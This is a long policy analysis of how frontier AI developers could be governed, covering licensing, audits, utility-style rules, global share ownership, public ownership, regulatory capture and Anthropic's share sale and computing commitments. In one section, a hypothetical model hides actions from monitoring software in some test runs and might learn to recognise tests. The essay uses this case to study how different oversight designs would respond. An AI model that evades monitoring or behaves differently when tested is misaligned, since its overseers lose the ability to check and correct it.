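Private shareholders would still own the developers, keep the profits and set the prices. Nobody could stop a model outright. An auditor could only withdraw a developer's certificate, which would expose the developer to lawsuits. Ball's proposal relies on self-interest. Developers would join for the legal protection, and auditors would stay strict because they could otherwise lose their licences. Amodei rejects the central trade of compliance for legal protection. He thinks a company that obeys safety rules should still have to pay for harm caused by its own carelessness.

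Auditors would compete for clients, which could encourage them to develop better tests or to go easy on the companies that pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still depend on tests that companies run themselves or on evaluators they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, to make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

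Audits also vary in how much they can establish, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rating them on a scale of "AI Assurance Levels." It recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also calls for many more auditors and for oversight of them.

### Public-utility rules

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman are more concerned with market power than with dangerous models. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they divide the industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. A company that dominates one layer can use its position against customers and competitors in another. Narechania and Sitaraman look for remedies in the law of railways, telephones and electricity.

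Non-discrimination rules would require a company to serve similar customers on similar terms, including customers that compete with it. For example, a developer that sells both access to its model and a coding assistant could not give its own assistant the newest model while offering rivals an older one. Separation rules would go further and stop one company from owning both businesses. They could also affect cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power.

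Price oversight would let a regulator review what a developer charges. This is the most intrusive part of utility law, and Goldstein and Salib's objection that price controls discourage innovation applies most strongly to it. A non-discrimination rule does less damage to innovation because a company can still charge a high price if it charges every customer the same.

Under these rules, private investors still own the company and keep whatever profit the regulator allows. The regulator controls the terms of sale, but it can't block a model on safety grounds unless another law lets it. Requiring equal access can even work against safety. If a developer limited a dangerous model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, a utility regulator would have to decide whether that was a reasonable precaution or unfair treatment of everyone else.

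Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance over lawsuits brought after a company has entrenched itself. Businesses that depend on access to AI would have reason to defend those rules.

### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more worried about seizure by the state. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more publicly traded companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad human-level abilities. People, governments and investment funds worldwide could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Each company would make its own commercial decisions, while its home government would set safety rules and could block development or sales.

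The result is a double veto. The company can refuse to build a product the government wants, and the government can stop a product the company wants to build. The company's veto works best if it has few competitors, because a competitor may build what it refuses to build. Bostrom acknowledges this but takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

The government would also give up some of its powers. It might promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Spreading data centres across several countries would make a seizure harder, because other governments could take the ones in their territory if the home government broke its word. It would also give thieves and spies more places to attack, so Bostrom recommends it only as far as security permits.

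He expects the arrangement's stability to depend in large part on who owns the company. Wealthy and powerful people with shares in the company would lose money if a government seized it. Foreign rivals would have a share of the profits and some influence over the company, which might make them a little less eager to race. Defence contractors protect themselves by spreading factories across important political districts. An AI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for lost jobs, so it would need other kinds of supporters.

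Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer to the rest of the world than American nationalization. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the world's people share an asset equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so an AI project that belonged equally to all of them would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92.

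The difference is small, and neither number is a good measure of control. Bostrom suggests that some shares might carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000. If founders held 1% of the shares at 1,000 votes each and all other shares carried one vote, the founders would have about 91% of the votes.

### Public ownership

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have argued since 2023 that governments should build their own AI models. A public developer would not have to please investors, and citizens could hold it to account through elections. Like Sitaraman and Pascal, Schneier and Sanders see public models as an alternative people could use alongside private ones.

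In one design, the state owns the developer, decides which models to build and sets the terms of access. It can charge users only what the service costs, or charge more and pay the surplus into the public budget. Supporters expect political accountability and a large number of users to protect this arrangement. A new government could still cut the developer's budget, and the developer would need a great deal of money every year to stay near the frontier.

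The nearest existing examples are modest. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public model well behind the leading commercial ones. The CREATE AI Act, introduced in Congress in 2023 and again in 2025, would give researchers access to shared computing power through a permanent national programme, but would not create a government-owned frontier developer. Bostrom knew of no national government openly running a frontier project in mid-2025.

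The table compares the designs in their simplest forms.

| Design | Who owns the developer? | Who can stop a model? | Who sets price and access? | Who receives the profit? | What is supposed to keep it in place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Private investors | The company or a government agency | The company, unless the agency blocks release | Private investors | One law for all American developers, plus export controls |
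| Licensed auditors | Private investors | Only the company; an auditor can withdraw its certificate | The company | Private investors | Legal protection for developers; auditors' fear of losing their licences |
| Public-utility rules | Private investors, perhaps with business lines separated | The company, or a safety regulator under some other law | The company, within the regulator's rules | Private investors, within any price limits | Rules set in advance; support from dependent customers |
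| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | The company or its home government | The company, within each country's rules | Shareholders, after tax | Wide ownership and promises not to seize the company |
| Public ownership | The state | The state | The state | The public budget, or users through lower prices | Elections and public support |

### How each design handles an ambiguous test

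The designs differ most over a developer's internal use of a new model before selling it. In *send them in*, Leicht argues for permanent oversight of the whole company because the critical moment for a government to intervene may come long before release.

Suppose a developer wants a new model to write code and run experiments for its research staff. In 400 test runs, the model hides an action from the monitoring software three times, a rate of 0.75%. The engineers retrain it, and it hides nothing in 300 more tests. If the retraining had made no difference, the chance of 300 clean runs would still be 0.9925³⁰⁰, or about 10%. The model might also have learned to recognise tests. At a rate of 0.75%, it would hide about 750 actions in 100,000 runs of real work.

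Under Amodei's principles, the developer reports both sets of tests before using the model. Embedded evaluators read the logs and question the engineers, and a government agency decides whether to intervene. The logs matter because outside testing has limits. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW, said in the report relayed by 凤凰网 that outside testing can show whether a model is able to do something dangerous. To judge the whole system, evaluators may also need to see its instructions, permissions and a record of what it tried to do.

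The decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. These results are probably too weak to stop the developer if the agency must show that the risk is unacceptable, but they could keep the model out of use if the developer must show that its safeguards are adequate. The waiting period applies regardless of the test results, so the model could not help build its successor for two or three months. The developer might try to get around this by describing some of the work as safety research.

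Altman and Brockman propose checking whether people can still monitor the model, which the tests leave in doubt. They don't say who would judge this, so the company would decide for itself, at least until someone named a judge.

A licensed auditor would see whatever its standards required the developer to disclose. It could refuse to certify the model, but the developer could use it anyway. The threat of refusal is especially weak for a model used only internally, because the legal protection in Ball's proposal covers misuse by customers, and such a model has no customers.

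A utility regulator would probably have no say, since the developer isn't selling anything. The regulator might get involved if rival software companies complained that the developer was keeping its best model for itself. It would then be under pressure to get the model released, even though nobody had established whether it was safe.

In Bostrom's model, the company's managers decide first, using the full test results, and the government can overrule a decision to go ahead. How much officials know depends on how oversight of the company is set up. Bostrom suggests that officials could work inside the company or sit on an oversight board, because ordinary rule-making may be too slow. A cautious company board could also refuse, but its shareholders would know that competitors might go ahead.

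The director or a minister makes the decisions at a public developer and can demand every record. The same government builds the model and judges its safety, so an outside check requires a separate inspector with the power to overrule the developer. A public developer's caution would also not directly affect private companies working alongside it.

### Thierer's warning about monopoly

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has warned against central control of AI since Microsoft and OpenAI called for licensing in 2023. He fears it would end in a regulated monopoly. A licence requires lawyers and inspections that large companies can afford but newcomers often can't. Officials also find a few familiar companies easier to supervise and may come to protect them from competition. His 1994 article *Unnatural Monopoly* blamed government policy for much of the Bell telephone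 company's dominance.

Hill accepts part of this argument. According to 凤凰网, she thinks continuous bank supervision is expensive and can favour large banks over small competitors. Amodei answers that the rules he supports fall entirely or mainly on frontier companies. That would spare most start-ups, but a challenger would take on the full cost of supervision just as it began to compete with the leaders.

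In the earlier entry model, fixed costs of $10 billion a year left room for four developers. If supervision added $3 billion a year to each company's costs, there would be room for three. Fixed costs would have to rise above $50 billion to leave room for only one. Compliance costs could therefore reduce competition, but they are unlikely to produce a monopoly on their own. A monopoly would probably require a regulator that refused licences to newcomers or a government that deliberately favoured one company.

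One version of Bostrom's plan includes such favouritism. If a single company led the project, the government might subsidise it, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors without antitrust objections. Thierer's warning applies much more strongly to that version than to licensing open to any company that meets the requirements.

### Whether Bostrom's model changes enough

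Bostrom says that the situation in 2025 already roughly resembled his model. Anthropic has since moved closer to it by selling shares to the public. Critics can reasonably ask what the plan would add, especially since it leaves the safety rules to governments. Wider shareholding would not help an agency interpret an ambiguous test. Bostrom also concedes that the chance to buy shares is not enough to make America's rivals give up their own AI projects.

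He replies that people should compare his model with alternatives that could happen. An ideal international organisation might be fairer, but governments could take years to create one, and it would have little experience of running a frontier company, whereas companies and stock markets already exist. The model also gives a reason to reject some changes, such as nationalization, even if it recommends few new ones. This is a good answer to anyone choosing between private and state ownership, but the model still needs a licensing system or something like it to deal with dangerous AI models.

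### The case for a ban

Some critics think all five designs permit something that governments should prohibit. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. That would be a technical reason to doubt case-by-case supervision, because a company could pass its tests and continue with official approval while the danger remained.

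Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too large to give up, and that developers can build it safely. The first reason counts mainly against a unilateral pause. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, since only the other two reasons would count against that.

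A ban would still require supervision. Officials would have to find large training runs, inspect the companies and decide which systems were too capable. They could make that decision easier by setting the limit well below the level they expected to be dangerous, so that measurement errors mattered less, but developers would then lose useful systems that might have been safe. Countries that joined the ban would also need a way to check that the others were obeying it.

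## The bargain between a state and a company it supervises

Every system of supervision that leaves a developer in private hands depends on the company's promise to obey its licence and the state's promise to let investors keep a reasonable share of the company's earnings. Supervision can last without goodwill if each side expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking its promise.

### What each side needs

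A frontier developer needs permission to sell its models wherever officials can withdraw them from the market, as in the European Union. It also needs a lot of electricity, and public authorities control much of how it connects to the grid. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic had already promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its own data centres.

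A developer's supply of chips also depends on governments. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its November share sale that it relied on factories in Taiwan and that trade restrictions or tensions with China could interrupt its supplies. A developer can do little about either risk without its government's help. It also needs courts to enforce its contracts and, as Anthropic found in California, to protect it from the government.

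In return, the state gets AI services for its agencies, tax revenue and an industry that keeps improving. Investors pay for the improvement. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which at most 27% went on serving customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. A government that scared investors away would keep today's models for a while, but would have to pay for new ones itself.

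The American government depends less on any one developer than that developer depends on it, because the government can buy from three leading developers and a developer can't easily move its staff, contracts and data centres to another country.

### How sunk capital weakens the company

A company's bargaining position is strongest before it invests. It weakens afterwards, a pattern that Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, called the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A government that wants a copper mine offers a foreign company generous terms, because nobody knows how much copper is there and the company could go elsewhere. Once the mine is producing, the risk has passed and the company can't move the mine. The original terms now seem too generous, so the government raises taxes or demands a share of the business.

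The mine is an example of sunk capital, an investment that its owner can't recover or move after making it. Expropriation risk is the danger that a government will take the value of such an investment by seizing it or changing the rules.

A state can use regulation to deprive investors of most of their return without seizing anything. Suppose a telephone company is considering a $100 million network. It would need $10 million a year to repay its investors and $3 million to run the service, so it builds only if it expects to earn at least $13 million a year. Once the network is built, a regulator can cut the company's revenue to $4 million. The company will keep operating, because $4 million still covers the running costs and closing down would earn it nothing. Customers get cheap calls, but only $1 million a year is left for investors instead of $10 million. Years later, nobody will pay for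 new lines.

In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller looked for ways to prevent this. They compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and found that private investment depended on limits on the regulator's discretion, limits on changing the rules, and institutions able to enforce both. Jamaica committed itself through a licence that promised shareholders a return of 17.5% to 20% a year and that the company could defend in court. The promise was expensive for customers, but a vaguer one might not have persuaded investors, because Jamaica had nationalised its telephone company in the 1970s.

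Five countries are too few to show how much each restraint contributed. Jamaica's solution, a detailed licence, would also suit AI badly. Such a licence reassures investors because officials can't easily change it, but a supervisor of frontier AI may need to change its rules whenever a model gains a dangerous new ability.

### When it pays to keep a promise

In *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions* (1994), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked whether a regulator might keep its promises even if no court could enforce them. They treated regulation as a repeated game, in which the same players interact repeatedly and can punish each other for past behaviour. A regulator that underpays a utility for its capital this year saves customers money, but the utility then stops investing.

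"The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions" examines, among other systems, rate-of-return regulation, under which a regulator sets prices so that a company recovers its costs plus a fair return on its capital. It finds that efficient investment could survive in a wider range of circumstances if the regulator had to cover only the cost of plant that was "used and useful", meaning plant that customers needed. A regulator that must charge customers for idle power stations during a slump has a strong reason to break its promise to cover the company's costs. The "used and useful" rule lets it lower customers' bills without breaking that promise.

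A much simpler model, for illustration only, shows what the promise depends on. Suppose the state can gain G once by expropriating a company. It then loses benefits from the company that are worth B this year and would have grown at a rate g. The state values a benefit one year away at a fraction d of its value today. Next year's loss is worth d(1 + g)B today, the following year's is worth d²(1 + g)²B, and so on. Adding up all the future years, the state keeps its word if

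G ≤ d(1 + g)B / (1 − d(1 + g)).

The formula holds only when d(1 + g) is below 1. The table uses B = 1 and, except in the last row, G = 10.

| Situation | d | g | Value of future benefits | Does the state keep its word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | No |
| Benefits grow 5% a year | 0.9 | 5% | about 17 | Yes |
| The same growth, but a 10% chance each year that the state stops needing the company | 0.81 | 5% | about 5.7 | No |
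| The same growth and no such risk, but the gain from expropriation doubles to 20 | 0.9 | 5% | about 17 | No |

In the second row, modest growth is enough to make the bargain hold when it would otherwise fail. The bargain fails in the third row because of a modest risk that the relationship will end. The state multiplies its ordinary discount factor of 0.9 by the 90% chance that it will still need the company a year later, which gives an effective discount factor of 0.81.

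If benefits grew forever and d(1 + g) were 1 or more, the sum would have no limit and the state should never expropriate, but no company's growth lasts forever. At 50% growth, with d still at 0.9, four years of future benefits are worth about 9 and five years about 13.4. A state that could gain 10 by expropriating would therefore do so if it expected the growth to last only four years, but not if it expected five.

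The model also assumes that investors never come back after a breach. If they returned after five years, the state in the second row would lose benefits worth only about 4.2, and it would gain by expropriating. A known final date would weaken the state's promise not to expropriate even more, because the state has no future benefits to protect in the last year. Investors therefore won't risk money that they could recover only then, which weakens the promise in the previous year too.

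The company faces a similar choice. Suppose it can gain E by evading its licence, perhaps by hiding a test result or training a model without approval. The state catches it with probability q and revokes the licence, which costs it future profits that would have started from P this year and grown at a rate h. If k is the company's discount factor, it obeys when

E ≤ q × k(1 + h)P / (1 − k(1 + h)).

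With P = 1, k = 0.9 and no growth, obeying is worth 9 to the company if the state is certain to catch a breach, but only 4.5 if the chance is one in two. Weak inspection therefore gives the company much less reason to obey. The state must also be willing to revoke the licence. A government that relies on one developer for its cyber defences may prefer to impose a fine, and the company will know that.

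The two conditions affect each other, because a state that threatens a company's future profits gives it less reason to behave well. A company that sees a 10% chance each year of losing its business to the state has a k of 0.81 instead of 0.9. With a 50% chance of getting caught, obeying is then worth only about 2.1.

### Who broke the bargain in Latin America

José Luis Guasch, a World Bank economist, collected the best-known evidence on how such bargains turn out. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004) covers more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean awarded between the mid-1980s and 2000. A concession is a contract that lets a private company build or run a public service for a fixed period, often 20 or 30 years.

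The parties renegotiated about 30% of the contracts. The rate was about 10% in electricity, 55% in transport and 74% in water, and the first renegotiation came after an average of only 2.2 years.

Companies started 61% of these renegotiations and governments 26%, whereas Vernon's account would suggest that governments started most of them. Many companies had won their contracts with very low bids and asked for better terms afterwards, when replacing them would have interrupted the service. Although a company's sunk investment gives the state leverage over it, the company also has leverage over the state when no one else can run a working service.

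Some renegotiations were sensible responses to currency crises or to mistakes in the original contract rather than breaches. Guasch also found that the parties renegotiated 17% of concessions awarded when a regulatory body already existed, compared with 61% of those awarded when none did. Countries with regulators probably differed in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the regulators. The pattern still supports setting up an AI supervisor before the companies and the government become dependent on each other.

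### Why a frontier developer is a poor thing to seize

A mine can produce for decades with little new technology, but an AI model loses its lead in weeks or months, so a government that seized one would have much less to gain. For illustration, suppose either asset yields 1 unit in the first year after seizure, and later yields are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per year. If the yield falls by 5% a year, as it might at a mine, the asset is worth about 6.9 units. If it falls by 75% a year because better models keep appearing, the asset is worth about 1.3.

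Manufacturing offers some support for this reasoning. In *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987), Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on the subsidiaries of American manufacturers and did not find that they steadily lost bargaining power, as mining and oil companies commonly did. A manufacturer that keeps bringing in new technology gives its host country a reason to keep the bargain.

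Rapid growth also helps restrain the government. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). But the model depends on what the state receives, not the company's revenue. If the gains go mostly to foreign customers and shareholders, growth restrains the government less.

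Forcing down the company's prices might look more attractive to a state than seizing it. Tom's Hardware estimated that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, marketing its products and paying resellers. A regulator could therefore cut Anthropic's prices by more than half without making its existing models unprofitable to run. But the cut would also remove the money for research, and the harm would show within a year or so, whereas telephone regulators could often leave the consequences to their successors.

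A sudden jump in capability would strain the bargain. If a developer built a model that could disable an enemy's computer networks, the state's gain from taking control might double or triple, while the benefits of leaving the company alone might barely change. In the last row of the table, doubling G is enough to make the state better off breaking its promise. The company would also be more tempted to break the bargain, since an unapproved model might put it far ahead of its competitors.

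### The price of taking control

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic named the Pentagon among the risks to its business. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government might take control of the company for much less than its market value, a risk he thinks Anthropic may have left out. The owners and the government could disagree about how much compensation is fair.

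Anthropic's unusual share structure could make that disagreement very large. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds shares that let it elect most of the directors. Neither holding carries a right to profits.

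If Congress authorised it, a government might try to take only these two holdings and leave the ordinary shares with investors. It could argue that it owed the holders almost nothing because their shares pay no income. The former holders would answer that control of a company worth $1.5 trillion is itself valuable, and the ordinary shareholders might seek compensation for any fall in the value of their own shares. The outcome in court is hard to predict. Even if the government paid little, the seizure could drive away researchers and investors.

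### Anthropic's computing commitments

Most reports of Anthropic's spending plans before the share sale were estimates, and they counted different things. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters reported in September that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and MarketWatch estimated in October that its deals could cost up to $807 billion. Anthropic then published its own total of $895.4 billion, which it raised to $900.9 billion in an amendment of 10 November.

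The final figure covers purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and supporting infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

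Some of these contracts are much easier to leave than others. The table shows the largest contracts with stated amounts, as Tom's Hardware compiled them from the first public version of the prospectus in October.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | No, except on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
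| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |

These commitments make the company more vulnerable, because it owes the money whether or not a regulator lets it sell anything. They also give powerful companies a stake in its survival. Google, Microsoft and Broadcom sell computing power or equipment to Anthropic, and all three joined a $26 billion private share sale, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A government that ruined Anthropic would hurt them too. This is the kind of protection Bostrom hopes to get from wide share ownership.

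The same companies could resist a safety pause. An opinion article in Common Dreams, written when the reported total was still $518 billion, argues that fixed commitments create "a powerful incentive against any pause", even one that Anthropic's own safety researchers wanted. The article proposes a federal licence under which an order to halt training would override "take-or-pay" contracts, which require a buyer to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Suppliers would bear some of the cost of a pause and presumably charge more to cover the risk.

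For now, Anthropic could survive a pause despite its commitments. The $70.7 billion due in the first year comes to about $5.9 billion a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) put the company's cash and short-term investments at $132 billion at the end of September, enough to make those payments for about 22 months without any revenue, before counting wages and other costs. The share sale has since added about $79 billion. If a regulator blocked one new model, Anthropic could still sell its older ones.

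The company's financial position tightens later. Its commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, compared with revenue of about $68 billion a year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes reported that Amodei has said he plans for growth near the bottom tenth of the range he considers possible. If growth is slower than that, a pause in 2029 could threaten the company in a way that one in 2027 would not.

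On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make that promise easier to keep when shareholders are impatient, but the company still has to repay its debts.

### How a regulator comes to serve the industry

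A company can also escape the bargain by winning over its supervisor, which is known as regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule that protects an industry from competition may cost each customer a few dollars a year, too little to make anyone attend a hearing. Each protected company gains millions, so it can afford lawyers, lobbyists and political donations. Stigler concluded that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

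He listed four favours an industry may want from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines from 1938 and never admitted a new major carrier. This capture lasted for decades but ended after Congress began removing the board's controls in 1978.

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that industries capture regulatory commissions as the commissions age. He described a four-stage life cycle. A scandal or a public campaign first creates pressure for a law. The young commission is then energetic but inexperienced, and the industry fights it. As public attention fades, the mature commission settles into routine and begins to share the industry's view of its problems. In old age it mainly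 protects the companies it was meant to control.

Bernstein generalised from American federal commissions, and not every agency follows this path. Some become strict again after a disaster. An AI supervisor might also be vulnerable from the start, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or hope to work there.

Capture and expropriation require opposite precautions. A regulator kept at a distance from the industry is harder to capture, but it may not care whether investors recover their money. Long licences and strong rights of appeal protect investors from a hostile government, but they also help established companies keep rules that favour them.

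### The dispute over capture in 2026

The charge of capture became prominent in September 2026, after Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and embedded evaluators. He suggested METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, as one evaluator. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied in a social media post, which Townhall quoted in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

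Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. If they insisted on new rules first, he would take it as a bid for regulatory capture. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, and to replace liability for dangerous products with an approval process. He also said METR had close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

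A second opinion article, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), repeats Thierer's concern that start-ups can't afford compliance. Liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does. The article adds that some of Anthropic's early investors also fund groups that campaign for AI regulation. It names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose from an approval process tied to model size. Audit costs can't be the reason, because by the article's own figures Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the previous year. A rule restricting open-weight models would threaten Meta more.

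Some people who want AI regulated share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but finds that all of his September proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf wants the government to impose the rules and enforce them with large fines.

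The developers' main reply is that a company that slows down alone loses customers while its competitors carry on. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz likewise takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. A joint slowdown creates a legal problem because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. Amodei has therefore asked the government to arrange, or at least allow, discussions among developers.

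Sacks's answer is inconsistent. He dismissed the antitrust worry, yet told the two companies that the easiest course was "to agree not to build" superintelligence, which is the sort of agreement the worry is about. His description of a duopoly also leaves out Google DeepMind, which has led at times. He is right that either company could legally slow its own work tomorrow.

Amodei's November outline would leave careless developers responsible for the harm they cause, so the charge about liability doesn't fit it. The outline also doesn't look like a plan written only to protect the leading developers. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind, so a leading developer that observed the outline's waiting period could lose much of its advantage.

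The much narrower draft bill that Anthropic supported in October is better evidence for the critics. Anthropic argued for strict rules in an essay but supported weaker ones in Congress, which invites the suspicion that it wants only the appearance of supervision.

A more practical problem is that the embedded evaluators would have a conflict of interest. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much for similar work alongside the company's staff will probably apply for one of those jobs eventually, and may be reluctant to offend a future employer. If the companies' investors pay the evaluators competitive salaries instead, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check. Public funding and a waiting period before an evaluator could join a company would reduce the conflict, but would also make the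 job harder to fill.

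## Electricity and gas: regulated local monopolies

American electricity companies have worked under a bargain of this kind for more than a century. A state commission lets one company serve an area without competitors, and in return the company accepts the prices the commission sets. The industry spent almost thirty years trying open competition and price control by city councils before it arrived at this arrangement.

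### From city franchises to state commissions

An early gas or electricity company needed a franchise, a city's permission to run pipes or wires through the streets. Many cities gave franchises to several companies and relied on competition to keep prices down, but competition seldom lasted. Troesken (2006), in *Regime Change and Corruption*, describes a price war in the late 1880s that cut the price of gas on Chicago's west side from $2.25 to $1 per thousand cubic feet. Within a few years the companies had merged and raised prices by 25%.

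Companies also bribed officials to get franchises. In 1894 four Chicago councillors took $25,000 each for supporting a railway company's franchise. After 1900 many states let cities set utility prices without the company's consent, and candidates began promising cheap gas. One Chicago mayor won office after promising to cut the price from 85 cents to 70. The city's own expert found that investors needed at least 77 cents to earn a reasonable return, so the city fired him and paid a replacement five times as much to recommend 70. The gas companies fought the decision for nearly two decades before they won in court.

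Samuel Insull, the head of Chicago Edison, had proposed a different system in 1898. *The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley, 2010) reprints much of his address to other electricity executives. Insull said that competition frightened investors, who then charged more for their capital. Interest was the largest part of the cost of electricity, so customers paid for expensive loans as well as duplicate equipment. He wanted each area to have one company, with public bodies fixing its charges at "cost plus a reasonable profit". He also hoped to prevent city ownership, which he thought would put politicians in charge of managing industry. Most of his audience opposed the idea at first.

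Wisconsin and New York created powerful state commissions in 1907. Geddes's *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* reports that Wisconsin's commission could fix prices, control new capacity and the sale of securities, and keep out competitors by refusing them a certificate. Another 27 states had passed similar laws by 1914.

Cities had also become too small to supervise the industry, because alternating current could carry power much further than early direct current, which worked only over short distances. Lyon and Wilson (2012) calculate in *Capture or contract?* that by 1917 an efficient power plant could serve a third of the population of an average state.

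### Holding companies and public power

Some electricity businesses also soon grew too large for a single state to supervise. Holding companies, which exist to own controlling shares in other companies, bought utilities across the country, and some were controlled by other holding companies. If half the shares are enough for control, an investor with $125 million can control $1 billion of utility shares through two holding companies, one controlling the other. Holding companies also charged their own utilities for management and engineering. A state commission could see those fees in the utility's accounts but had trouble examining a parent company in another state.

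Insull's group collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small shareholders. Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which broke up the sprawling groups and put the rest under federal supervision. The utilities themselves stayed private, and state commissions continued to set their prices. By the test of stability used here, the arrangement recovered from a serious shock.

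Congress had also tried public ownership. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* traces this effort to the First World War, when the government began building a dam and explosives plants at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to take over the site and promised a city with a million jobs. Congress turned him down and in 1933 created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that generates electricity and sells most of it through local public distributors.

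Supporters of public power wanted a "yardstick", a public plant whose prices would show whether private companies charged too much. A commissioner of the SEC, the federal securities regulator, said in 1936 that supporters saw it as the only way to bring rates down far enough. The comparison was never quite fair, because a public body pays less to borrow and doesn't pay the same taxes. Public and private ownership have existed side by side for more than ninety years. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) displaced private companies in its region, but private utilities still serve most Americans elsewhere.

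### How a rate case works

A commission sets a utility's prices in a proceeding called a rate case. The company submits its accounts, customers and the commission's staff challenge them, and the commission decides how much revenue the company may collect:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + allowed return × capital base

The capital base is the value of the plant and wires the company has paid for and not yet written off. Suppose it is $1 billion and loses $50 million of value a year. If the company spends $300 million a year on fuel, wages and maintenance, and the commission allows an 8% return on the capital base, allowed revenue is 300 + 50 + 80 = $430 million. A company that sells 4 billion kilowatt-hours a year would then charge an average of 10.75 cents per kilowatt-hour.

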